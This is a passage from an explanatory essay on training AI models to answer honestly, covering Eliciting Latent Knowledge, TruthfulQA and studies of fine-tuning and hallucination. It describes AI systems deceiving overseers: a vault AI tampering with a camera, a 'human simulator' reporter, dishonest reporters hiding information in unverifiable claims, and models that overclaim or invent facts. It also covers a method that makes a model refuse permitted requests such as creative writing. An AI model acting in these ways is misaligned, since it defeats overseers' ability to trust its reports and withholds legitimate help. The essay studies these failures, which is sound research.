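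The instrumental policy may also be easier to learn. A model that already predicts people well can reuse that ability to predict labellers, but to answer honestly, it must learn to translate its own picture of the world into words. Christiano reports hearing a more optimistic view from many machine learning researchers, who think that honest answering is a natural rule and that smart enough models will learn it.

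### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned the problem into a thought experiment. An AI operates the locks and traps of a vault that holds a diamond, and its owners can see inside only through a camera. Part of the AI, the predictor, uses the footage so far and a proposed plan to predict what the camera will show next. The AI carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to people.

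Some plans produce excellent footage because they tamper with the camera. To predict that footage, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. The owners therefore add a "reporter", a second output with access to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions in plain language. They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened, and hope that its answers stay true in cases too complicated for people to follow.

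The table shows how two possible reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traps stopped the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief took the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief took the diamond and taped a photo of it over the lens | The diamond | No | Yes |

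The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and reports which description fits. The human simulator gives a model of a person only the footage and the plan, and reports what that person would conclude. The two agree on every case that people can label correctly, so they get the same scores in training.

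A preference for simple rules may not favour the translator. The translator only has to look up where the diamond is, but if the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, finding "the diamond" among them could be more complicated than simulating a person. Extra cameras help only until the AI finds a plan that fools them all.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas, and it awarded 32 prizes from 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family rewarded reporters for giving different answers in situations that look identical on camera, since a human simulator can't tell these apart. But a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person would find plausible. Another family rewarded reporters for being useful to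 a second AI. But a reporter could encode useful information in made-up claims about things nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the Moon.

ARC rejects a training method if it can describe one coherent case, however unlikely, in which the method fails. Its counterexamples therefore show that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but they are not evidence that ordinary training usually produces human simulators.

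### Christiano's remedy

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a way to remove the instrumental policy's advantage. He used invented numbers to compare how much information is needed to specify each part of a model. The model of the world takes a trillion bits. The instrumental policy adds only 1,000, because it can use the description of people already in that model to predict what they would say, while the intended policy adds 10,000, because it has to specify what words mean. A learning process that prefers short descriptions would therefore choose the instrumental policy.

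Christiano's plan gives the model two outputs, one for the honest policy and one for the instrumental policy, and specifies the model in two stages. The first stage fixes both outputs and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in those facts, on condition that the two outputs agree on the training questions. This condition rules out nearly every description of people except those in which they use language correctly. Describing people therefore takes about 10,000 fewer bits, which offsets the bits needed for the honest output. The total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental policy alone.

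To make training more likely to produce an honest policy, Christiano adds a second way of labelling. The simple process is to ask a person on the scene. The careful process is to combine camera footage, answers from many people and help from other models. The training data include some cases where the careful process revealed an error in the simple one, so a policy that predicts the simple labeller's answers no longer fits the data.

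A policy that predicts the careful process still fits, but Christiano assumed that it takes 2,000 bits, partly because a model can't easily simulate other models as large as itself. By his count, this gives the honest combination a 1,000-bit advantage. He called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic". To keep labelling errors from undoing the advantage, he also suggested that graders compare pairs of answers and record a verdict only when one is clearly worse.

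Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, worked through the first part of the plan with Christiano. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes several ways a dishonest model could be favored over an honest one. The count assumes that dividing the world model between the two stages adds nothing to the total, which may be false. A dishonest model can also use the second stage to impose a different condition, such as that one part of each training input must predict another, and so lower its own count.

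Hubinger considered requiring the outputs to agree on every possible input, not just on the training data. But people can't answer every question correctly, so the requirement has to exempt questions that the people in the world model wouldn't understand. A model can then meet the requirement by describing people who understand nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it was basically fatal to that version of the plan. A model can also describe people who always avoid some complicated situation, so that it never has to work out what they would say in it.

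A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that most questions have many honest answers, and that choosing the most useful one requires knowing what the questioner cares about, which is close to predicting a person. This difficulty matters more for experts. Christiano replied that graders could penalise only clearly wrong answers and settle separately which true answer is most useful.

The analysis concerns an idealised learner that weighs descriptions by their length, so it doesn't predict what a real network would learn. The second labelling process is still useful in practice, because a model that predicts careful labels will make fewer mistakes than one that predicts hasty labels, even if it repeats the mistakes that the careful process misses.

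### Did larger models repeat more falsehoods?

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides the best-known early evidence that real models copy human errors. Its 817 questions, also used in the Professor Smith experiment, are designed to provoke "imitative falsehoods", false answers that the training text makes likely. A model that predicts this text better should give such answers more often.

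When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version's answer was "You smash a mirror", and the largest version's was that you would have seven years of bad luck. Across all the questions in their benchmark, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% for the smallest version to 20.4% for the largest. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94%.

Part of this fall occurs because the benchmark counts "No comment" and irrelevant truths as true, and small models gave more of these answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%. When choosing just over half of the questions, Lin and colleagues also discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage.

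Two checks support their explanation anyway. In a different family of models, which they hadn't used to filter the questions, larger models also did worse than smaller ones. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

The scoring rule matters for personas too. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Most of the gain came from answers that avoided committing to a claim. Some of the early gains from careful personas on this benchmark, such as Professor Smith's, may also have come from such answers.

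The trend with size soon reversed. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that among newer models with further training or better-filtered text, scores rose with size among the largest versions. An Anthropic model improved only after further training on a prompt that encouraged honest answers; without that training, it still got worse as it grew. By January 2025, according to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the highest scorers were often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

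However, high scores on TruthfulQA are now hard to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A later official version has two options per question, but *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that a basic statistical model could still distinguish true answers from false ones using six surface features, including length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation.

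TruthfulQA is therefore good evidence about the base models of 2021 but weak evidence about current ones. The later gains show that a model trained on human text need not copy popular errors. They show less about errors that experts share, because the answer key is based on reliable published sources.

### Truthfulness as a persona

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how a model trained on unlabelled text could learn to separate truth from falsehood. Reliable authors tend to resemble one another, for instance in how formally they write and which facts they accept. A model that groups them together acquires a "truthful persona", which it can extend to topics on which it has seen no labels.

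To test this, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant model, on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Knowing the truth about blood types doesn't help with a question about the climate, so they took any improvement as a sign of a general tendency to be truthful. The table gives the percentage of answers that people judged truthful.

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen TruthfulQA questions | A separate set of misconceptions |
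|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers to TruthfulQA | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers to TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| Ordinary web questions (MS MARCO) | 21.3 | 49.2 |

After fine-tuning, the model's TruthfulQA score from an automatic judge rose from 39.0% to 74.4%. It also rose in whole categories that the researchers had left out of the training data. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which suggests that fine-tuning brought out something the model already had. On the separate set of misconceptions, the score rose by about 5 points, but the margin of error was more than 10 points either way.

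The persona may also be shallower than it looks. Joshi and colleagues note that many of the benchmark's questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct, and this kind of cue is among the surface features that reveal the true answers. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a model that has learned to say "nothing, anyone who says otherwise is just superstitious" about breaking mirrors and stepping on pavement cracks might say the same about sticking a fork in an electrical socket.

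A second experiment avoided this problem by using invented arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on equations, each labelled with its "author". Each of the four operators had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version, two of the authors nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each of the three was truthful about only two of the operators.

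The researchers then showed the networks new authors using only three of the operators, and tested the networks on the fourth. When the data included consistently truthful authors, the network predicted that a new author who had been truthful with all three would be truthful with the fourth. Without such authors, it showed no clear pattern and tended to predict falsehoods even from the most truthful new author. The persona formed only when truthful authors had something recognisable in common.

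Simple readouts recovered both the true and the false answer from the network's internal state, whichever author it was imitating. If large models work the same way, truthfulness training may only need to change which answer they output. This supports Christiano's optimists, because an honest answer would require no extra computation. But the networks were tiny, and the experiment made true and false answers equally easy to compute.

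An expert simulator can also repeat mistakes that most experts share. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with what most experts in a field agree on. A persona learned from such text would have repeated the mistaken consensus about ulcers.

### Reviews of films that do not exist

In *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, Armstrong objects to the idea that a model simulates characters at all. He asked ChatGPT to review invented films as fictional characters known for their honesty, such as Spock from *Star Trek*, and it wrote confident reviews. He argues that a faithful simulation would have had the characters say they hadn't seen the film. Armstrong thinks this happens because people who haven't seen a film rarely answer questions about it online, so a text predictor learns that questions about films are followed by opinions.

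Commenters defended the simulator view in several ways. One suggested that ChatGPT simulates a skewed sample of people, those who have an answer. Another pointed out that asking for a review in Spock's style implies that he has watched the film. A third proposed that the model simulates Spock in a world where the film exists. Spock is fictional anyway, so there is no obvious reason to prefer a world where he exists and the film doesn't.

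These replies are reasonable, but the third commenter conceded that this kind of reframing is possible in essentially all cases. If a simulator can invent the world as well as the character, the view is compatible with any answer, and the character's honesty is little evidence that the answer is true. For example, a user who asks an honest pharmacologist persona about a drug that doesn't exist may get a sincere account of its side effects that is true only in an invented world where the drug exists.

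Armstrong's evidence is a handful of conversations with an early ChatGPT, which are too few and too old to establish how often this happens now. But they show that training has to teach a model to question the premise of a request, as well as to play someone honest.

### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

The discussion so far leaves open the empirical question of whether a model trained to be honest on questions with known answers stays honest on the rest.

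*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats the question mathematically and points out that rewarding true answers may still produce a model that is dishonest outside its training data. Like ARC's counterexamples, this shows that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs.

Training on checkable questions can itself teach a model to bluff, meaning to make claims it can't support. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when reinforcement learning with automatic checks has this effect, and offers a way to predict it before training and a training schedule that avoids it. But the experiments used small open models on an artificial task, coding and school mathematics. They didn't cover open-ended questions, where an expert simulator would be most useful.

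Current models differ widely in how often they overclaim on real work. *K-Bench* (2026) tested models on real requests to scientific AI agents and flagged answers that claimed more than the agent's work supported. The rate ranged from 6.4% to 68.2% across models. A GPT-5.6 model overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, although their overall scores were nearly equal. *K-Bench* takes this spread as a sign that developers can train this kind of honesty, though its results don't show which training choices made the difference.

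Evaluators without an answer key could try to judge a model's honesty from its internal activity. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models whether their last message was a lie, and trained a detector on their internal activity as they answered yes or no. The detector's median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest statements, was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Asking "Were you being honest?" instead lowered it to 0.79. The detector is useful for research, but too unreliable to certify any single answer.

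The most direct evidence about what carries over comes from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which trained models to say in a second message whether their first was true. Normally the correct report matches both the facts and what the model believes. To separate the two, the researchers chose hard exam questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. They took this consistency as a sign that the model believed the answer.

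Training the model to give admissions that matched the facts but contradicted its belief mostly failed to make it honest in new situations. Most of the benefit returned when the admissions matched its belief but contradicted the facts. Consistency is only a rough measure of belief, and this is a single experiment. If the result holds more widely, a specialist who corrects a model's sincere mistake may improve that answer while teaching the model to say things it doesn't believe.

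## When the expert knows more than the model

Correct training answers can still teach a model to make things up. When an expert answers every question correctly, the model can learn both the content of the answers and the habit of always answering. It can then apply that habit to questions where it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

Suppose an expert answers 1,000 questions, all correctly. The model that imitates her can correctly answer 600 of them and has a 10% chance of guessing right on each of the other 400. The table compares answering every question, as she does, with answering only the 600.

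| Policy | Right answers | Confident errors | Admissions of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer, like the expert | 640 | 360 | 0 |
| Answer only when the model knows | 600 | 0 | 400 |

Copying the habit adds 40 right answers and 360 wrong ones. That makes sense in a pub quiz, where a wrong guess isn't penalised, or in an exam that gives no credit for "I don't know". It is a bad policy for a patient asking about a dose, who could have asked a pharmacist instead. She can't tell the 640 right answers from the 360 wrong ones, because the model gives them all in the same tone. So she should be only 64% confident in any answer, including the 600 that the model knew.

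Ordinary training on the expert's answers pushes the model towards the first policy. Suppose a user asks when a small clinic opened, and the model can only narrow the answer down to ten equally likely years. The expert always names a year, so the best-scoring prediction gives each of the ten years a probability of 10% and "I don't know" zero. This is a calibrated forecast of what the expert will write. But the software then draws one year from the distribution, and the reader sees a single date, stated as firmly as the expert would state it.

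The model can also know more than the expert. Suppose a second expert answers 600 of another 1,000 questions and declines the other 400, while the model knows the answers to those 600 and to 300 of the 400 she declined. If the model copies her, it gives 600 right answers and declines 400 questions, when it could have given 900 and declined 100.

### Acting on information the model never saw

The AI researcher Leo Gao described both problems in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning means training a model to reproduce expert demonstrations, as in supervised fine-tuning on an expert's answers. In Gao's main example, a person has better common sense than the model, so they rarely need to ask a clarifying question. The model learns to ask just as rarely, although it needs to ask more often.

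Gao's argument rests on a line of probability theory. Let *x* be what the expert writes and *h* be something that she knows and the model doesn't. The model's best prediction of her text is

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

which averages over everything that *h* might be. Drawing a text from this average is mathematically the same as first drawing a value of *h* at random, according to how likely the model thinks each one is, and then writing what the expert would write if she had observed it.

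A doctor who has just read a patient's blood results might write, "Your potassium is slightly low, so don't stop the supplement yet." If the training example includes the patient's message but not the results, the model can learn from it that doctors state potassium levels, but not how to read them. Given a new patient's message, it may make up a plausible level and give advice as if it had seen the results.

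Developers could put everything the expert saw into the training example, but experts rely on a great deal that nobody writes down. Gao points out that if the developer forgets to include something, the model fills the gap with a guess without indicating that anything was missing.

The hidden difference can also be a skill. Suppose the expert and the model see the same sums and both have a calculator, but the expert is better at mental arithmetic. A model that copies how often she uses the calculator will use it too rarely.

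Gao considers excessive caution less dangerous than making things up, though it wastes effort and can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. A model can learn both faults from an expert who knows more than it does in one field and less in another. For example, a cardiologist's answers might teach it to make up answers about reading heart scans and to withhold what it knows about pharmacology.

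Gao expected the problem to persist in far more capable models, because copying never rewards a model for matching its confidence to its knowledge. Reinforcement learning can do so by giving overconfident answers a lower reward, but only if the reward measures the right thing. If it doesn't, the model may learn to exploit it. The post offers an argument and cites things GPT-2 and GPT-3 made up as examples, but it doesn't test whether copying caused these errors.

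### When a model takes its own guess as evidence

An invented fact can also distort what the model writes next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on many of these games correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to play without being told where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

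The same error occurs when experts are fallible. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses, A or B, and that an expert who has examined the patient names the right one 90% of the time. If the expert says A, the probability of A is

P(A | expert says A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now the model has to name an illness without any examination results. It has learned that experts diagnose A half the time and B half the time, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks A. "The diagnosis is A" is then part of the text it is continuing. If it treats these words as it would treat an expert's, it gives A a probability of 90%. The correct probability is still 50%, because the model has no new information about the patient.

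The correct calculation treats the model's own statement as an intervention, written P(A | do(say A)). An intervention is a value set from outside, so it carries no information about what would normally have caused it. Pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" doesn't make a storm more likely. Likewise, the model saying A doesn't make A more likely, so P(A | do(say A)) equals P(A), or 0.5.

Later evidence may not correct the mistake. Suppose a test result is twice as likely under B as under A. The probability of A should fall from 50% to 33%. But a model that counted its own guess as evidence started from odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, and the result only reduces them to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. A result 1,000 times as likely under B would make both calculations strongly favour B. More generally, Ortega and colleagues point out that the error is small when the observations are very informative,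 and disappears if the model has all the information the expert acted on.

They also simulated a gambler facing five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A simulated expert played the best machine 60% of the time. An imitator that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of 20 rounds. An imitator that learned only from the payouts ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs. With only three runs of each kind, these results illustrate the problem but don't establish how often it occurs.

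In a language model, this problem comes from an otherwise useful skill. The network trained on Andreas's toy encyclopedia correctly inferred the type of author from propositions it had read. When the network writes the propositions itself, the same inference is a mistake unless something outside the network determined them.

Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model acts first and the expert then shows what she would have done at that point. The model's penalty depends on how little probability it gave to her choice, and training continues from the model's own action. This teaches the model how an expert responds after a model's guess, which may be poor. Stored transcripts of experts are not enough, because once the model departs from a transcript, the rest no longer fits. Their analysis is about ideal predictors and doesn't measure how large the effect is in today's assistants,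 which developers have trained partly on the models' own output.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on unfamiliar answers causes errors. They took questions from a database of simple facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and sorted them by whether Google's PaLM 2-S base model could already answer them. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which was true of 36% of the questions.

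They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. It performed best, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference.

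With 50 passes, the model memorised everything and its test accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned)

Accuracy is in per cent, and both quantities in brackets are shares of the whole dataset. If half the dataset is unknown to the model, learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points to accuracy, and learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2. The drop was roughly linear, so each additional unknown fact the model learned lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

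The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly with every set of examples was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning where an obscure town is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company, although this effect was less than half as large.

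Training only on facts the model always recalled didn't give the best results either. Accuracy was 40.5% after that training, compared with 43.6% after training on facts the model recalled with some sets of examples but not others. This suggests that including some facts a model recalls less reliably helps it use what it knows.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", which provides a real counterpart to the 1,000-question example. Their percentages for when training stopped at its best point work out as follows per 1,000 test questions.

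| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 430 | 570 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 363 | 224 | 413 |

After the change, the model gave 67 fewer right answers and 346 fewer wrong ones. Unlike the ideal model in the first example, it still got 38% of the questions it attempted wrong, so it had learned only roughly what it did and didn't know.

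This result is old and comes from one model, using short questions and far more passes through the data than most developers use. The early-stopping result is mildly reassuring for a developer who trains briefly. But a model that stops training early also learns few of the expert's new facts, which may be why the developer hired the expert.

### Learning from a better-informed writer

The same problem can arise with whole paragraphs. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-2 7B to write short biographies, using examples the model had written either on its own or with a search tool that supplied relevant documents. The search tool made the biographies considerably more accurate. The table shows the average percentage of a biography's claims that a fact-checking program found to be supported.

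| Model | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 39.1 |
| Original model with search | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the biographies written with search | 35.7 |
| Preference training, its own more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones | 41.6 |
| Preference training, biographies written with search over its own | 23.5 |

Fine-tuning on better biographies made the model slightly worse at writing them. Preference training on them did much more damage, raising the average number of false claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. This is probably because the preferred biographies contained more details that the model couldn't have known, so the training rewarded it for supplying such details, and without the search tool it had to invent them.

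The same model wrote both sets of biographies, so differences in writing style can't explain much of the result. The comparison suggests why student models in Gudibande and colleagues' experiments could pick up ChatGPT's style without its accuracy.

For general instructions, *FLAME* kept human answers to requests for things like stories but replaced those to factual requests with the model's own. It also added preference training that rewarded accuracy. On Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, the full method raised the factuality score by 5.6 points over standard training without making the model worse at following instructions.

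### Removing claims the model cannot recall

Replacing an expert's answer with the model's own discards everything the expert contributed, including the parts that the model could have learned to express well. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove only the claims that a model doesn't know. They call the general approach knowledge-aligned fine-tuning and their main method Recall Rewrite. It works as follows:

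1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits a training answer into separate claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini checks whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
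6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

If the claim is that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, for instance, one question might be "Where was Marie Curie born?" and another "Which famous physicist came from Warsaw?" Using several questions makes the result less likely to depend on a lucky guess or a question that gives away its own answer.

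The training data were 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection written by volunteers. For Qwen3-4B, a small open base model, about 79% of the claims that needed knowledge passed the test. The researchers evaluated the trained models' descriptions of 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu benchmark, about half of which have no Wikipedia page, and their biographies of 500 people.

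Their most informative experiment varied, as far as possible, only the share of known claims in the training answers. Each version of the training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known share of claims in training | WildHalu claims supported | Biography claims supported | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 of 500 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 of 500 |
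| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 of 500 |

Training only on known claims clearly helped, but there was hardly any difference between training on half known claims and training on none. This looks more like a habit that forms once the model has seen enough unfamiliar claims than like the straight line that Gekhman and colleagues found. But three points can't establish the shape, and the answers in the 0% version also contained fewer claims on average (12.6, compared with 16.5 in the 100% version). The experiment used one base model and one dataset.

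All three models saw the same 302 refusals in training, but only the model trained entirely on known claims refused often. A plausible explanation is that missing knowledge reliably went with a refusal in that model's training data. In the data for the other two models, missing knowledge usually went with a confident answer, so training did little to link missing knowledge to refusal.

These refusals complicate the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning. On biographies, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%, but it also raised the number of refusals from 4 to 252. Supported claims fell by half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell much further, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. Part of the improved percentage must come from declining to write about obscure people, since Becker and colleagues found that the refusals were mostly about subjects on which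 the ordinary model had made things up.

A more common measure, FActScore, makes the gain look larger. It averages the share of claims in each answer that are supported, and in this study it counted each refusal as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100%. On biographies, Recall Rewrite scored 76.4%, compared with 34.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. Without the refusals, the averages would be about 52% and 34%.

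Some of the refusals were also plainly wrong. On a separate test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 requests, and most of the refused requests were for creative writing. On questions about invented concepts, it identified 66.3% of the fakes, compared with 43.9% for the ordinary model, but a larger share of its refusals were to questions that did have an answer. It performed about as well as the ordinary model on coding and mathematics.

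Becker and colleagues tried the first step of FLAME, training on the base model's own answers, and the share of supported claims fell slightly on both tests. But their model was much smaller than the one *FLAME* used for general instructions, and they left out the preference training. A small model's answers contain many errors, and training on them may reinforce those errors. Training on the model's own answers did help when the researchers first removed the claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

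Later training can provide some of the same benefit. OLMo 3 is an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version after each training stage. On biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% after supervised fine-tuning to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. An expert's unfamiliar claims may therefore do less harm in a finished assistant than in a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning.

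Nobody hired specialists for these experiments. Open Assistant's volunteers wrote about everyday subjects, and a small model had already learned most of what they claimed. A reasonable inference is that specialists' answers would contain more unfamiliar claims and so do more harm. A larger base model would have learned more of those claims, which would tend to reduce the harm. Studies of medical fine-tuning provide more direct evidence on whether specialist material helps.

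### Has the model learned to guess, or has it forgotten?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, propose that learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. The explanation so far has been that fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering without knowing. They first repeated the earlier design on small open models. As a Qwen model learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. There was no such drop when they trained it only on known facts.

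To separate the explanations, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model couldn't have known the country of either kind, so both should teach it to answer without knowing. But training on a million city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million random labels lowered it by at most 4.

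With 10,000 new facts, city-like names caused a drop of 10.3 points. Replacing one part of each name with random characters reduced the drop to 7.2 points, replacing two parts reduced it to 3.8, and using fully random labels reduced it to 2.1. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the names that later caused larger drops were more similar to its representations of real cities.

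Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a "key", a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and facts share the same storage. Teaching the network that Bergadena is in Greece changes its score for "Milan is in Greece" by approximately

learning rate × strength of the push towards "Greece" × overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan

If the keys overlap a lot, many such changes can eventually push "Greece" above "Italy" as the answer for Milan. If they hardly overlap, the answer stays "Italy" however many new facts the network learns. Facts whose correct answer led by a wide margin should also last longer.

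If forgetting is the main problem, a developer can keep the expert's unfamiliar answers and change how the model learns them. The researchers briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy, and then trained the model on the new facts with a penalty when its output probabilities drifted from the copy's. This technique, called self-distillation, cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. Penalizing changes to the weights didn't work nearly as well.

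However, the two explanations concern partly different errors. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the 360 errors are on questions that the model could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues don't measure such errors, because they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning. Their experiments show that forgetting causes the errors they count, but a model that forgot nothing might still invent answers to questions it could never answer.

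The random labels are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model might learn to guess about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without also learning to guess about real places like Milan. Gekhman and colleagues cite a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024) that fits this idea. When a fine-tuned model gets an unfamiliar question, it tends to give the kind of answer that its training data paired with unfamiliar questions.

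Forgetting also can't easily explain why the same training refusals led to many more refused biographies in one version of Becker and colleagues' experiment than in the others, since that is a difference in when the model answers. Both mechanisms probably operate, and a developer who uses self-distillation to protect old facts would still need to train the model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

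The forgetting explanation implies a risk for expert training. Specialist facts are often about very similar things, such as drugs in the same family or neighbouring genes. If their keys overlap as those of the city names did, teaching a model about a new drug could damage what it knows about an older one. Kaplan and colleagues tested the role of overlap only with places and countries, so this is still a prediction.

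### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

All of these methods have to determine what a model knows, usually by asking it questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, show that a model can fail such a test on a fact that is stored in its weights. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

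The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% even when they could write out their thinking first.

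Models had the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group but only 63.3% in the second. Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the passage mentioned two things, though they could usually pick the right answer from a list.

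In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. At this rate, if the model in the 1,000-question example had stored all 400 of its missing answers, thinking would recover 160 to 260 of them, bringing its total to between 760 and 860 right answers without it learning anything new. So before training a model to say "I don't know", it is worth checking whether it can answer when given time to think.

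This also affects which expert answers to keep. If the model has stored a fact but recalls it unreliably, an answer about that fact may be especially useful because it can teach the model to retrieve it. That would fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that facts the model sometimes recalled made the best training examples. A filter that kept only perfectly recalled claims would discard these answers. Recall Rewrite is more lenient, since answering two of five questions correctly can be enough, but it tests the base model without letting it think first and will still remove some stored facts.

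Calderon and colleagues tested only facts from Wikipedia, which is probably in every large model's training data, often many times over. Much of what specialists know appears there rarely or never. A cardiologist's answer may depend on a trial published last month, a patient's chart or something she has noticed over years of practice. Thinking recovered at most about a fifth of the facts the models hadn't stored. For the rest, a model has to look up the answer, ask for it or say that it doesn't have the answer.

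## How training data shape whether a model means well

A model can have the right answer and still mislead the person who asked. An adviser with good will tries to serve the asker's real interests and doesn't deceive them. An adviser can be polite, agreeable or accurate without having good will, though people easily confuse these qualities with it.

Suppose a woman with advanced cancer asks her doctor whether the next treatment might cure her, and he knows it won't. Answering "Let's stay positive" is polite, but it may lead her to plan for years she won't have. A well-meaning doctor can choose gentle words and ask how much she wants to know, but he wouldn't leave her believing the treatment might cure her.

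Now suppose she wants to stop treatment and travel. If she understands what she is giving up, a well-meaning doctor can agree, because the choice depends on what she values. But she may want to stop because she has read that the drug shortens lives, when it prolongs them. A doctor who agrees without correcting her pleases her but risks shortening her life.

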